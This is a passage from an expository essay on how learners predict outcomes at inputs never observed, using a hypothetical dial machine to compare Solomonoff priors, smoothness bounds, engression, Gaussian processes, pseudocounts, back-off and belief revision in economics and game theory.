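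Supporters of Solomonoff's approach know about the difficulty. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) discusses grue as one of the problems, and *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) lists short sequences and dependence on the machine among the method's weaknesses. According to *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), for any short sequence and any continuation there is a machine on which the method predicts that continuation, but the effect disappears as the sequence grows.

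That reassurance doesn't extend to setting 4, because trials at settings 1 to 3, however many there are, can't change the relative weights of two rules that agree at those settings.

We have very wide freedom in choosing a machine. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites a 2015 result by Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter that any policy in any environment can be optimal for some choice of machine. Ebtekar and colleagues add that we can describe any prior as a preference for simplicity by inventing a code that gives short names to whatever the prior makes probable. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) similarly treats the choice of language as part of a learner's bias.

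Sterkenburg traces a further problem to an argument by Hilary Putnam. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can construct a sequence by working out the predictor's probabilities at each step and then choosing a digit to which it gave at most 50%. The sequence is computable, but the predictor never learns it. A predictor that learns every computable sequence, as Solomonoff's does, must therefore be uncomputable. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that supporters can't answer this criticism and criticism of the choice of machine at once. They defend the choice of machine by appealing to long-run convergence, and they answer the charge of uncomputability by appealing to computable approximations, but no computable approximation has the same long-run behaviour as Solomonoff's predictor.

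Ebtekar and colleagues respond by giving up the search for a neutral machine. They measure the length of a program for someone who already has all the information we possess, which they call our information vantage point. By this measure, the text of *Hamlet* has a short program, because a few words are enough to find it. They prove that another method can outpredict theirs only to the extent that its own code already contains information about the data. Their approach resembles Goodman's appeal to entrenched words, but is backed by a theorem, and it gives us a good reason not to fault our method when a rival gets setting 4 right by luck. It doesn't show that the prediction from our vantage point is correct. If none of our information bears on whether the machine jams, "always yes" may be shorter for us only because of the words we happen to use.

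### Must a prior be justified in general?

Sterkenburg and Grünwald think that critics of machine learning ask for the wrong kind of justification. Many standard methods need both data and a model, such as a set of candidate rules or a prior, which the user supplies to express assumptions about the problem. We can then ask whether the method makes good use of that model. They follow philosophers such as Elliott Sober, who argued that every inductive inference needs some assumption, but that this doesn't mean they all need the same one.

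This makes it possible to defend ordinary learning methods against methods that do the opposite. Suppose a learner picks, from a finite set of F rules, the one with the fewest errors on n training trials. Its expected error on new trials exceeds that of the best rule in the set by at most √(ln F / 2n), which is about 7 percentage points with 16 rules and 300 trials. A learner that picks the rule with the most training errors has an expected error within the same margin of the worst rule's.

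The guarantee covers only new trials from the same distribution, so it doesn't apply to setting 4. "Always yes" and "yes except at setting 4" fit the training data equally well, so the prediction there depends on an arbitrary tie-breaking rule.

The choice of model can be just as arbitrary. In the example with 19 inputs, Ebtekar and colleagues compare two models, each a set of 361 rules. The first contains all the straight lines, in arithmetic that wraps around at 19, and the line that fits the three observations gives 0 at input 0. The second adds the same cubic expression to each line, and it contains a rule that also fits the observations but gives 9 at input 0. A preference for small sets, as in learning theory, can't decide between them because they are the same size. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that the model itself needs a justification, and that looking for one leads back to the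 general problem of induction.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues look for that justification in the kind of data the world produces (*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, 2023). They point out that almost all of the rules in a uniform prior are incompressible, meaning that no description of them is much shorter than a full list of their outcomes. But they used trained neural networks to compress real labels, from standard image collections and from tables in many fields, which would be practically impossible if the labels were random.

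They also found that the networks themselves are biased toward simple patterns. They generated number sequences from short arithmetic formulas and measured the probability that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, assigned to each. The probability fell exponentially as the shortest formula for the sequence grew longer. Even language models with random, untrained weights produced repetitive strings of digits far more often than chance would. Networks designed for images did well on tables of data, such as airline delays, after the researchers rearranged each row into a picture.

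This is strong evidence against treating all rules as equally likely. It explains why learners that favor simple rules do well on so many problems, and it lets us dismiss most of the 288 quintillion rules. It is less helpful at setting 4, where both candidates are simple. Machines that always work and machines that jam at one setting are both common enough that we can't tell which kind we have just from knowing that the world is compressible. Goldblum and colleagues measured performance mainly on fresh examples from the same sources as the training data, and they explicitly distinguish the problems of the no-free-lunch theorems from failures on inputs of a new kind. Wolpert's reply to earlier arguments from program length also applies here. Those arguments start from a particular prior, so it is unsurprising that some methods then do better than others.

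Many Bayesians would say that a prior was never supposed to create knowledge. Sterkenburg calls it the "establishment view" that a prior expresses a person's inductive assumptions, which have no absolute justification. An engineer who has seen the wiring diagram can put 99% on a jam at setting 4, and that prior reflects information about the machine. A learner that chose the same 99% by describing outcomes in yo and nes lacks that information. The two priors are identical and lead to the same prediction, but only the engineer's gives a customer any reason to avoid setting 4.

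### Using people's judgment as the prior

If priors are useful when they express knowledge, a machine learning system might do better with people's knowledge than with whatever prior its design implies. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a way to do this, called "Learning the prior". *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* (Barnes, 2021) explains a simplified version using photographs of dogs.

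We have a set of photos labelled by breed, in which every husky is standing on snow. We want labels for a second set, in which some huskies are on grass. The people who will help us don't know the breeds. A neural network trained on the first set might learn that a photo with a white lower half shows a husky. This rule works perfectly on the first set but fails on the second, and people would find it a strange definition of "husky".

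The scheme has the following steps:

1. A computer searches for a text of instructions, z, such as "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf".
2. People judge how plausible various texts are before seeing any labelled photos, and one network learns to imitate these judgments.
3. People also read a text, look at a photo and say how probable each breed is. A second network learns to imitate them.
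4. The computer chooses the text with the highest total score, which is the log of its plausibility plus the log of the probability given to the correct label, summed over all the photos in the first set.
5. People use the winning text to label a sample of photos from the second set.
6. A final network trains on those labels and then labels the rest of the second set.

Suppose the first set has 100 photos, and two texts each lead people to give the correct label for each photo a probability of 90%. People consider the fluffy-dog text 10% plausible and the white-background text 0.01% plausible. With natural logarithms, the scores are −12.8 and −19.7, so the fluffy-dog text scores higher. But snow is easier to recognise than a wolf-like appearance. If the white-background text led people to give each correct label a probability of 98% instead, its score would rise to −11.2, the higher of the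 two, even though people consider it far less plausible.

The unobserved inputs disappear in the fifth step. The first set had no photos of huskies on grass, but the final network trains on labeled photos of them. Like any network, it still has a strange prior, but this matters less because its training photos are a random sample of the photos it must label. Barnes acknowledges that the network could still fail in ways too rare to appear in that sample.

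The labels, however, are people's judgments, not observed outcomes. The difference is small for huskies, because people know a lot about what breed names usually refer to, but large for the dial. People might read "each click adds 20 percentage points" and label setting 4 with an 80% chance of success. The final network's loss would then include a term for setting 4, and training would bring its prediction to 80%. If the machine jams at that setting, the prediction will be wrong because the label was wrong.

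The main objection, which Richard Ngo made in the comments on Barnes's post, is that people are very bad at assigning prior probabilities even to fairly simple statements. Ngo considers this the main reason we need science. The instructions would also have to contain a great many claims about the world, and Ngo saw no way, even in theory, to assign a probability to all of them together.

Barnes agreed that people aren't necessarily good at this, but answered that we have no better prior than a person's with AI assistance. If such people thought a neural network's prior was better than their own, they could use it. In Barnes's view, science doesn't replace the prior, because infinitely many theories fit any data we collect, and we still prefer the simple and elegant ones. To deal with the long list of claims, people would only have to judge whether a change to the text made it more or less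 plausible, though Barnes was unsure how serious an obstacle the list would be in practice. The post describes the idea as more of a research proposal than an algorithm.

Barnes is right that deciding to trust some other prior would itself be a human judgment. But the option of switching to a better prior helps only if people can recognise one. They can compare priors by their record on questions that somebody later answered. No such record exists for setting 4, so people would have to judge how well success at the other settings, or on other machines, predicts success there.

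## How far does a smoothness assumption reach?

Someone may expect setting 4 to succeed 80% of the time, probably without having compared every possible rule for the dial, because they think one more click won't change the machine much. A smoothness assumption makes this idea precise by limiting how fast the outcome distribution can change as the input changes. It requires much less than a full prior, since a single number is enough to specify the limit.

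Suppose the chance of success can change by at most 20 percentage points per click. If the chance is 60% at setting 3, it must be between 40% and 80% at setting 4. Copying the nearest tested setting gives 60%, the middle of this range, and continuing the straight line gives 80%, the upper end. The limit rules out a jam, which would require a drop of 60 points in one click.

The range widens with a looser limit or a greater distance from setting 3.

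| Largest change per click | Range at setting 4 | Range at setting 5 | Range at setting 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 40% to 80% | 20% to 100% | 0% to 100% |
| 30 points | 30% to 90% | 0% to 100% | 0% to 100% |
| 50 points | 10% to 100% | 0% to 100% | 0% to 100% |

The table treats the rates at the first three settings as known. With only 100 trials at setting 3, sampling error of about 10 points either way would widen the first range to roughly 30% to 90%. More trials would remove the extra 20 points of width but leave the original 40.

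In *Engression*, Shen and Meinshausen (2023) propose measuring how much such an assumption leaves open by its extrapolation uncertainty. This is the furthest apart that two functions can be within a given distance of the support if the assumption allows both and they agree everywhere on the support. If it is zero at every distance, the class of functions is "extrapolable". Straight lines are extrapolable because a line's values on the support determine the rest of it. If the function can change by at most L per unit, the uncertainty at distance δ is 2Lδ, which for setting 4 is 2 × 20 × 1 = 40 points. If we also assume that the success rate never falls, the range shrinks to 60–80%.

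A class of functions can be extrapolable and still be wrong. If we allow only straight lines, every line that fits the data gives 80% at setting 4, even if the real machine jams there.

A range is sometimes enough. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023) uses limits of this kind to estimate how well a new policy for choosing actions would do, based on data collected under an old policy that never took some of those actions. For the customer who divides the time equally between settings 3 and 4, half of the trials succeed 60% of the time and the other half between 40% and 80%, so the overall rate is between 50% and 70%. An older approach by Charles Manski assumes only that outcomes stay within known bounds, which here would give a range of 30% to 80%.

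### Why it helps to have neighbours

On the smooth dial, continuity is enough to settle a position inside the support, such as 2.5, because trials keep landing closer to it. We don't need to know the limit on how fast the outcome can change there. If that limit were a hundred times looser, trials a hundred times closer would leave the same margin of error.

Position 4 is one unit from the nearest possible trial, so with a limit of 20 points per unit, the range of possible success rates there never gets narrower than 40 points. Without a number for the limit, continuity doesn't give us a range, because a success rate can fall continuously from 60% at position 3 to zero at position 3.001.

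A gap in the middle of the data is easier to fill. Suppose the dial never stops between 1.8 and 2.2, and the success rate is 36% at the left edge of the gap and 44% at the right. With a limit of 30 points per unit, the left edge allows 30% to 42% at position 2 and the right edge allows 38% to 50%, so the rate there must be between 38% and 42%. With a limit of 20 points per unit, the rate must be exactly 40%, because the curve can climb 8 points in 0.4 units only by rising at the maximum rate across the whole gap.

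### Taking the limit from the data

So far we have just picked a limit. Pfister and Bühlmann instead estimate one by assuming that the curve's slope outside the support stays between its lowest and highest values inside the support.

A dial's success rate varies smoothly with its position. It is 20% at position 1, 45% at position 2 and 60% at position 3, and its slope falls steadily from 30 to 10 points per unit. To bound the rate at position 4, we draw two lines from a position inside the support, one with the lowest slope and one with the highest. At position 4, the lines from position 3 reach 70% and 90%, those from position 2 reach 65% and 105%, and those from position 1 reach 50% and 110%. We keep the highest lower value and the lowest upper value, so the range is 70% to 90%.

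Pfister and Bühlmann prove that every function that matches the true curve on the support and satisfies the assumption lies within these bounds. On the support, both bounds equal the true curve, so the method changes nothing where data are plentiful, and the user doesn't need to know where the support ends.

The same idea works with higher derivatives. The second-order version assumes that the slope changes no faster or slower outside the support than inside it. In our example, the slope falls by 10 points per unit throughout the support, so it must keep falling at that rate and reach zero at position 4. The predicted success rate there is exactly 65%, which is outside the first-order range. Both versions seem to express the idea that nothing new happens beyond the data, but their predictions conflict here, and we can't use trials between positions 1 and 3 to choose between them.

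Anyone who needs a single prediction can take the midpoint of the bounds, which Pfister and Bühlmann show has the smallest worst-case mean squared error. For the original dial with a limit of 20 points per click, the midpoint is 60%. It is off by at most 20 points, while the straight-line prediction of 80% could be off by 40. This is a reason for a cautious person to choose 60%, but it doesn't make 60% more likely than 80%.

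Pfister and Bühlmann also tested the first-order assumption on two real data sets. One relates the dry mass of a tree's foliage to the area of its crown, and the other relates the age of abalone, a kind of shellfish, to measurements such as length. They sorted the first by crown area and the second by length, cut each into eight parts, and predicted each part from the other seven. Four standard methods produced intervals meant to contain 80% of outcomes. The intervals did so when the data were split at random, but contained less than 80% on some of the sorted parts. Widening the intervals using the bounds corrected this shortfall but left them somewhat too wide.

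This is encouraging evidence that slopes often behave similarly in neighbouring ranges. But it comes from ranges where somebody had measured the outcomes, and Pfister and Bühlmann acknowledge that any mathematical guarantee for extrapolation must rely on "uncheckable conditions".

### When noise carries information

Limits on a curve's slope concern the average outcome or some other summary of the distribution. Shen and Meinshausen get further with an assumption about where the noise enters. Regression models usually add noise to the outcome, Y = g(X) + η, but theirs adds it to the input before applying the function, Y = g(X + η).

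A hypothetical machine produces a powder and has a loose dial that nobody has turned past 3. When the dial reads x, the machine's actual setting is x plus a random jitter. The jitter has a median of zero and follows the same distribution at every reading. Output always rises with the actual setting. We know all this, but we don't know how large the jitter can be or the shape of the curve relating output to the actual setting.

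At reading 2, the largest output is 12 grams. At reading 3, the median output is also 12 grams, and the largest is 20. Because output always rises with position, equal outputs must come from equal positions. The median output at reading 3 comes from position 3, so the largest jitter must move the machine from 2 to 3, a distance of one unit. The 20 grams at reading 3 therefore came from position 4, and the median output at reading 4 would be 20 grams.

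If the noise had instead affected the outcome directly, the outputs at reading 3 would scatter around 12 grams and give no information about position 4.

Engression, a neural network method, takes advantage of this. The network receives the input and some random numbers and generates a possible outcome. Its training loss is the average distance between generated and observed outcomes, minus half the average distance between pairs of generated outcomes. The second term stops the network from always producing the same value, and the loss is lowest when the network reproduces the full outcome distribution.

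If the noise enters through the input and the curve is strictly monotone, smooth and nonlinear, engression with unlimited data recovers the curve beyond the edge of the support, by a distance equal to the largest possible noise value, so larger noise allows further extrapolation. Under the same conditions, a model with noise in the outcome has infinite extrapolation uncertainty. Ordinary regression doesn't benefit from the input noise because it fits only the mean or a single quantile.

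The gain is smaller for the mean than for the median. The mean output at reading 4 depends on positions up to 5, which the machine never reached.

In effect, the machine had already run at position 4 when the dial read 3 and jitter added one unit, and engression infers this from the outputs. It must still assume that a reading of 4 without jitter has the same effect. That assumption is false if a catch jams the machine whenever the dial itself points to 4. We can partly check the assumption, because a loose dial spreads the outputs more where the curve is steeper, but other kinds of noise can produce the same pattern.

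For our original dial, the spread of outcomes adds no information, because each outcome is either success or failure and the probability of success determines the whole distribution.

If the noise is added to the outcome, engression's assumption is wrong. Shen and Meinshausen analyse this case for a quadratic curve with data at only two inputs, and find that the fitted curve approaches a straight line. Suppose the data are at inputs 2 and 3, where the true averages are 6 and 12, and the true average at input 4 is 20. Engression would predict about 18 at input 4. Ordinary quadratic regression has no unique answer, since infinitely many quadratics pass through two points.

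One test compared engression with ordinary regression at predicting nitrogen oxides from hydrocarbons in air pollution data, training only on the quarter of the data with the lowest hydrocarbon levels. Both methods used the same network designs, with 3 to 9 layers and ten random starting points each. Both did well within the training range. Beyond it, the regression networks gave widely different predictions, while engression stayed accurate for some distance and then became moderately less accurate.

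### Perturbing the text that a language model reads

*Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (Cen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adapts this idea to models that write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The input is the text so far, and most texts that people give a model never appeared in its training data. In both training and use, the paper's model picks some tokens at random, inserts synonyms of them at random positions, and predicts the next token from the altered text, repeating this for each prediction.

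They prove that such models extrapolate perfectly, in the sense that models which agree on the training texts agree everywhere, if every new text has the same distribution of altered versions as some training text. The model then always gives the two texts the same prediction, which is correct only if people would also continue them in the same way. On the dial, we could satisfy the condition by treating setting 4 as setting 3, but we would then be certain of 60% at setting 4 even if the machine jams there.

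Another of their theorems drops this condition. Suppose the model replaces each token with a random one with probability β. Two models that agree on the training texts can then differ by at most 2(1 − β) on a text one token away from the training data. The difference is the largest gap between the probabilities the models assign to any set of next tokens, so it can never exceed 1. The bound is 0.2 when β is 90%, but it rises to 1.95 when β is 2.5%, which rules out nothing. The experiments on real text inserted synonyms instead of replacing tokens, but they used a perturbation intensity of 0.025, so the theorem probably doesn't explain much of their success.

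Cen and colleagues simulated an artificial language in which each token depends only on the one before. They used 500 short sequences as training data and measured errors in predicting what follows a token that never appeared in them. Perturbation reduced these errors, especially with a large vocabulary. However, they drew the next-token probabilities for each token independently, so the training data contained no information about what follows an absent one. The improvement probably comes from averaging over many tokens, which makes the predictions less extreme.

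In the real-text experiments, three small, older models were trained on Wikipedia articles, and their writing was scored with Mauve, a measure of how closely generated text resembles human text.

| Model | Wikipedia test text, standard training | Wikipedia test text, with perturbation | Web pages, standard training | Web pages, with perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
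| GPT-2 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.58 |

The method clearly helps on unfamiliar text, but it helps about as much on text from the training source, so better extrapolation may not be the main reason for the gain. In a test with GPT-2 on web pages, perturbing only during training or only during use did not significantly improve results. This fits the theory, in which the perturbation is part of the model and so must be applied at both stages.

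A follow-up paper, *Learning Perturbations to Extrapolate Your LLM* (Cen, Gu and colleagues, 2026), lets the model learn its perturbations and applies them to the numerical vectors that represent tokens. In simulations, this gave lower errors on unseen token pairs than the fixed word-level method, though the advantage shrank as the vocabulary grew. Most of the simulated data contained the kind of perturbation the new method assumes, which favored it.

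### Smoothness written as a prior

A Bayesian can express smoothness as a prior over curves. The usual choice is a Gaussian process, under which the curve's values at any finite set of inputs have a joint normal distribution, as *Gaussian Process Kernels for Pattern Discovery and Extrapolation* (2013) explains. The user chooses a mean for the curve and a kernel, which specifies how strongly the values at two inputs vary together. With a variance of 1, the popular squared-exponential kernel is

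k(d) = exp(−d² / 2ℓ²),

where d is the distance between the inputs and ℓ is the length scale. A long length scale makes distant values similar, so the curve changes slowly.

Suppose the prior mean is 0, the prior variance is 1, and we observe a value of 1 at one input without noise. The rules for normal distributions then give a prediction of k(d) at distance d, with a variance of 1 − k(d)². At one length scale from the observation, the prediction is 0.61 and the variance is 0.63. At two length scales, they are 0.14 and 0.98. At three, the prediction is 0.01 and the variance is above 0.999, so both are almost back to their prior values.

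*Quantifying the Quark Gluon Plasma* (2021) calls this behaviour mean-reversion and warns that robust extrapolation requires either a non-zero mean function or a kernel that links distant inputs. The growing variance usefully indicates that there are no observations nearby, but the prediction itself drifts towards whatever mean the user chose.

The length scale determines how soon this happens. The next table shows its effect one unit away from the data, for the single observation of 1 and for the dial. The dial column uses a prior mean of 50% and treats rates of 20%, 40% and 60% as exact.

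| Length scale | Prediction from one observation of 1 | Variance of that prediction | Predicted success rate at setting 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.98 | 51% |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 58% |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.11 | 74% |

The success rate has risen with every click, but with a length scale of 1, the learner predicts a lower rate at setting 4 than at setting 3 because the prior mean of 50% pulls the prediction down. Changing that mean to 0% lowers the prediction at setting 4 from 58% to 37%.

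Learners often estimate the length scale from the data. *Gaussian Process Kernels for Pattern Discovery and Extrapolation* describes processes with this kernel as "simply smoothing devices", since the length scale is all a learner can estimate about how their values at different inputs are related. An estimate from settings 1 to 3 measures how quickly the curve varies there. To use it at setting 4, we have to assume that the curve doesn't vary faster there. Pfister and Bühlmann make a similar assumption about slopes.

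Other choices of mean function lead to different extrapolations. A decision tree sorts inputs into groups and normally predicts each group's average outcome, so its predictions go flat outside the data. In *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees*, Andonovikj, Džeroski and Boškoski (2026) instead fit a Gaussian process within each group and estimate its mean function along with the length scale. In their illustration, the predictions continue the upward trend outside the data and the intervals widen. The true curve also continues upwards, and if it had levelled off, the ordinary tree might have done better.

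### How far apart are two inputs?

A limit on the rate of change requires a measure of distance. For the dial, we could count clicks, which seems natural, or volts. Suppose the first three settings supply 10, 20 and 30 volts, so that a limit of 20 points per click is the same as 2 points per volt across them. At setting 4, the limit per volt allows anything from 0% to 100% if the setting supplies 60 volts, but only 58% to 62% if it supplies 31. As with the names for outcomes, the prediction depends on our description, though we may be able to tell whether clicks or volts matter if we know how the machine works.

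With several inputs, distance from the data can be a poor measure of how hard an outcome is to predict, even if each input has a sensible scale. If the outcome depends only on a patient's age, an unusual height doesn't make it harder to predict. Pfister and Bühlmann therefore measure extrapolation by the gap between their bounds, relative to the ordinary noise in the outcomes. They ran a simulation in which half of the test inputs lay outside the support. When they accepted predictions in order of distance from the data, errors rose sharply after the first half. When they ordered predictions by the gap instead, they could accept about three quarters before errors rose sharply.

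Slavutsky and Blei give an example with one input variable, where the model has to learn the boundary between inputs where the answer is mostly yes and inputs where it is mostly no. A model trained on inputs clustered around the boundary also does well far from it, but a model trained only on inputs at the two extremes does badly in between.

Some inputs have no useful distance from the training data. The 16-year-old cancer patient from earlier is a known number of years younger than the youngest adult in the data, so a limit on how fast risk changes with age would give a range of risks. A tumour site that never appears in the data has no such distance from the sites that do. Pfister and Bühlmann's method accepts categorical inputs only if the training data cover their categories.

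*Learning to Extrapolate* (Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) uses the differences between inputs in another way, by describing a new input as a familiar input plus a familiar change. Setting 4 is setting 3 plus one click, and the experimenter has seen setting 3 and the effect of one click, but not the effect of one click from setting 3. The learner turns the starting point and the change into two lists of numbers, multiplies them entry by entry, and adds up the products. If short lists are enough to describe the true relation, and the training data cover enough combinations, the error on new combinations is at most a fixed multiple of the training error. A straight line needs lists of only two numbers, so this approach can give 80% at setting 4. It can't predict a jam there, because one click from setting 1 or 2 never caused one.

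### Is a limit easier to defend than a prior?

One objection is that a limit on the rate of change is itself an assumption about the region where we have no data. Trials at settings 1 to 3 can rule out a limit that is too strict, such as 10 points per click when the rates rise by 20, but they can't show that a limit is loose enough for setting 4.

The same is true of a prior, which must also specify how likely every possible curve is. A limit on how fast the curve can change doesn't require those probabilities. The customer described earlier needs a success rate above 40% to make a profit. If the rate can't change by more than 20 points per click, setting 4 will at worst break even. The customer therefore only needs to know whether one click could lower the rate by more than 20 points. An engineer may be able to tell from how the machine is built, without choosing between a 25% and a 75%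 chance of a jam.

In one respect, though, the limit assumes more than the two Bayesian learners who disagreed about setting 4. Both treated a jam as a real possibility, whereas a limit of 20 points per click rules it out. To allow a jam, the limit would have to be at least 60 points per click, and the range at setting 4 would then be 0% to 100%.

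## Can a default hypothesis stand in for the missing outcome?

A learner needs a default if it must return a number at setting 4 even when no smoothness limit narrows the range. People use "default" to mean three things. A fallback prediction is a number or rule that the learner uses when it has no data for an input. A reserve hypothesis is a full alternative account of the machine that the learner adopts only after its main account has failed. A catch-all is the hypothesis that none of the learner's stated hypotheses is true.

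### Falling back on the overall rate

The simplest fallback is the pooled rate of 40%, which ignores the dial setting. We can test this approach by leaving out each tested setting in turn and predicting its rate by pooling the other two. Pooling predicts 50% at setting 1, where the experimenter observed 20%, and 30% at setting 3, where the experimenter observed 60%. It is right only at setting 2. A straight line through the other two points predicts all three rates correctly, though that doesn't rule out a jam at setting 4.

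The pooled rate also depends on how the experimenter divided up the trials. If there had been 1,000 trials at setting 1 and 100 at each of the other two, with the same success rates, the pooled rate would have been 300/1,200, or 25%, even though the machine was the same.

A common way to build a fallback into the formula is to add pseudocounts, which are imaginary trials. Let m be the default success rate and c the number of imaginary trials. After s successes in n real trials, the prediction is

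(s + cm) / (n + c).

With m = 40% and c = 10, the prediction at setting 1 is 24/110, or about 22%, so the default hardly matters there. At setting 4, s and n are both zero, so the prediction is cm/c, which equals the default m for any positive c. Pierre-Simon Laplace's suggestion of one imaginary trial for each outcome gives 50%, but someone could choose a different number. The textbook section *Learning Probabilities*, from *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, treats the choice of pseudocounts as part of designing the learner and warns that the method works badly for inputs that are rare in the data. It recommends other methods for those inputs and for inputs that never appear.

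### Backing off to a shorter context

Back-off uses the data to choose the fallback. It comes from models that predict the next word of a text by counting what followed the same few words in the training text. In *N-gram Language Models*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give the example "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", which is likely to be followed by "clear" but not by "refrigerator".

Suppose a model predicts the next word from only the last two, and "so beautifully" never occurs in its training text. Its formula for the probability of any word after "so beautifully" gives 0/0. *N-Grams and Language Models* (Singh, 2024) describes falling back on two-word sequences when there are too few examples of a three-word sequence, and on the frequencies of single words when there are too few two-word examples. If "beautifully" occurs 50 times and "clear" follows it twice, the model gives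 "clear" a probability of 4%.

Pseudocounts would do much worse here. With one imaginary occurrence of each word in a vocabulary of 20,000, every word, including "refrigerator", would have a probability of 1/20,000 after "so beautifully". Pseudocounts would also distort predictions for contexts that were observed. A word that followed some context in 50 of 100 cases would drop from 50% to 51/20,100, or about 0.25%. This is why Singh says Laplace's method takes too much probability away from sequences that occurred.

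Back-off works when the dropped part of the input matters little once we know the rest. For example, the last word often helps a lot in predicting the next one, with or without the word before it. Developers can check this on fresh text, which nearly always contains sequences missing from the training text, by comparing the predictions with the words that actually came next. Singh also describes interpolation, which mixes the estimates from long and short contexts and uses such held-out text to set the weights. But the missing sequences are unobserved by chance, and the same kind of source eventually produces them.

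Even in language, a shorter context can mislead. "Kong" may be frequent in a newspaper, so a model that backs off to single words will give it a high probability after any unfamiliar word, although it rarely follows anything but "Hong".

The dial is our only input, so dropping it returns us to the pooled 40%. If other experimenters had tried setting 4 on machines of the same make, we could instead drop the machine's identity and keep the setting. That would probably be a much better fallback, but it requires outcomes at setting 4, which our experimenter doesn't have.

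### Changing hypothesis after a surprise

A fallback prediction does not explain how the machine works. Economists have studied people who keep whole explanations in reserve. *Modeling the Change of Paradigm* (Ortoleva 2010) gives the example of an investor whose economic model implied that a financial crisis was very unlikely. When the crisis comes, the investor may decide that the model was wrong from the start and look for another.

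Ortoleva's decision maker has a list of priors and a "prior over priors" that gives each a weight. At first they use only the prior with the most weight. When news arrives, they update that prior by Bayes' rule if it gave the news a probability above some threshold. Otherwise, they multiply each prior's weight by the probability it gave the news, switch to the prior with the highest product, and update that one instead.

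Here is how this could work if the experimenter's process unexpectedly selected setting 4.

| Prior | Weight | Chance of setting 4 on a trial | Success rate there | Score after setting 4 comes up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The process never selects 4 | 0.90 | 0 | not given | 0 |
| The trend continues | 0.07 | 1% | 80% | 0.0007 |
| The machine jams | 0.03 | 5% | 0% | 0.0015 |

The decision maker adopts the third prior and predicts certain failure. A Bayesian who averaged over the whole list would predict a 25% chance of success. If the third prior had given setting 4 a 2% chance instead of 5%, its score would have been 0.0006, and the decision maker would have predicted an 80% chance of success. A small change in how often a jamming machine would be set to 4 therefore moves the prediction from 0% to 80%. Ortoleva gives several reasons why someone might still use one prior at a time, including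 the effort of working out what every model predicts and the risk of overfitting with complicated models.

The model does supply an outcome at setting 4, but somebody wrote that outcome into the list beforehand. Ortoleva requires every possible event to have positive probability under at least one prior on the list, so a gap like ours can't arise. Ortoleva also requires a single best prior after every event, and calls this essential. Without it, a uniform prior over all possible priors would be compatible with any way of forming beliefs, so ignorance about which prior to adopt would help no more than ignorance about the machine.

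### Reserve beliefs in a fixed order

Some models rank the reserve beliefs in a strict order, like Kemeny's lists of distributions, so there is no need to calculate scores. *Ordered Surprises and Conditional Probability Systems* (Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid, 2022) gives the example of a person who expects a coin to land on heads or tails. Their second belief is that it lands on an edge, with probability 7/8 for the normal edge and 1/8 for a worn one. Their third is that it lands on one of two marked spots. The person then learns that the coin landed either on the worn edge or on a marked spot. The second belief gives this a positive probability, so the person uses it and concludes that the coin is on the worn edge.

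Ortoleva's rule can give the opposite answer. If the three beliefs have weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, the second scores 1/3 × 1/8 = 1/24 and the third scores 1/6, so the rule selects the third and we conclude that the coin is on a marked spot. Dominiak and colleagues prove that an ordered list is a special case of Ortoleva's model, and that ordered lists are equivalent to the conditional probability systems that Roger Myerson introduced into game theory. For the dial, the list's order alone would determine whether we expect 80% or a jam.

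*Lexicographic Probabilities and Choice Under Uncertainty* (Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel, 1991) lets lower-ranked beliefs affect choices before any surprise. In one example, a person's first-ranked belief is that a die will land on a face, and their second-ranked belief is that it will land on an edge. One bet pays if face 1 comes up. Another pays $1 if face 2 comes up or the die lands on any edge. The person takes the first bet if it pays even a cent more than $1, but if it pays exactly $1 they take the second, because it also pays on an edge. A customer with beliefs like these would choose between two machines based on setting 4 only if the machines were equally good on everything the customer expected to happen.

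A ranked list can also fail to give a prediction. Halpern (2018), in *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability*, notes that conditioning remains undefined for an event with probability zero at every level. With only the two levels above, a die that landed on a corner would again give 0/0. Blume and colleagues add a third level for corners, which gives the prediction a value they chose.

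### Beliefs about moves that nobody makes

Game theorists can't easily ignore such events, because whether a move is worthwhile depends on how others would respond to it, even if nobody makes it. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, therefore require a game's solution to include players' beliefs at every point where they might have to act, including points that their strategies never reach.

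Rasmusen (2005), in *Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information*, illustrates the difficulty with a university that can't tell which applicants to its economics PhD program love the subject. Only 10% of the population does. The university's payoff is 20 from admitting someone who loves economics and −10 from admitting someone who hates it. A rejected applicant loses 1. In one equilibrium, nobody applies because everyone expects rejection. The university then can't use Bayes' rule to decide what to believe about someone who applies anyway, because the rule requires dividing by the probability of an application, which is zero.

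The university could keep the population figure of 90% haters. Admitting the applicant would then be worth 0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 10 = −7, so the university should reject. But haters lose from applying whether or not they are admitted. Under the intuitive criterion, the university therefore assigns them probability zero and should admit the applicant. Rasmusen also offers an argument for 100% haters, on the grounds that anyone foolish enough to apply when rejection is certain lacks the good taste to love economics.

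As long as the university would reject applicants, nobody applies, so it never discovers its mistake. Similarly, a customer who expects setting 4 to jam has a reason never to try it.

One remedy in Rasmusen's chapter is to assume that a few students love economics and also enjoy writing applications. Applications then have positive probability, and Bayes' rule implies that every applicant loves economics. But if we assumed instead that a few students who hate economics enjoy writing applications, we would conclude the opposite. Another approach assumes that players occasionally make mistakes, and Rasmusen points out that the result depends on which mistakes are more common.

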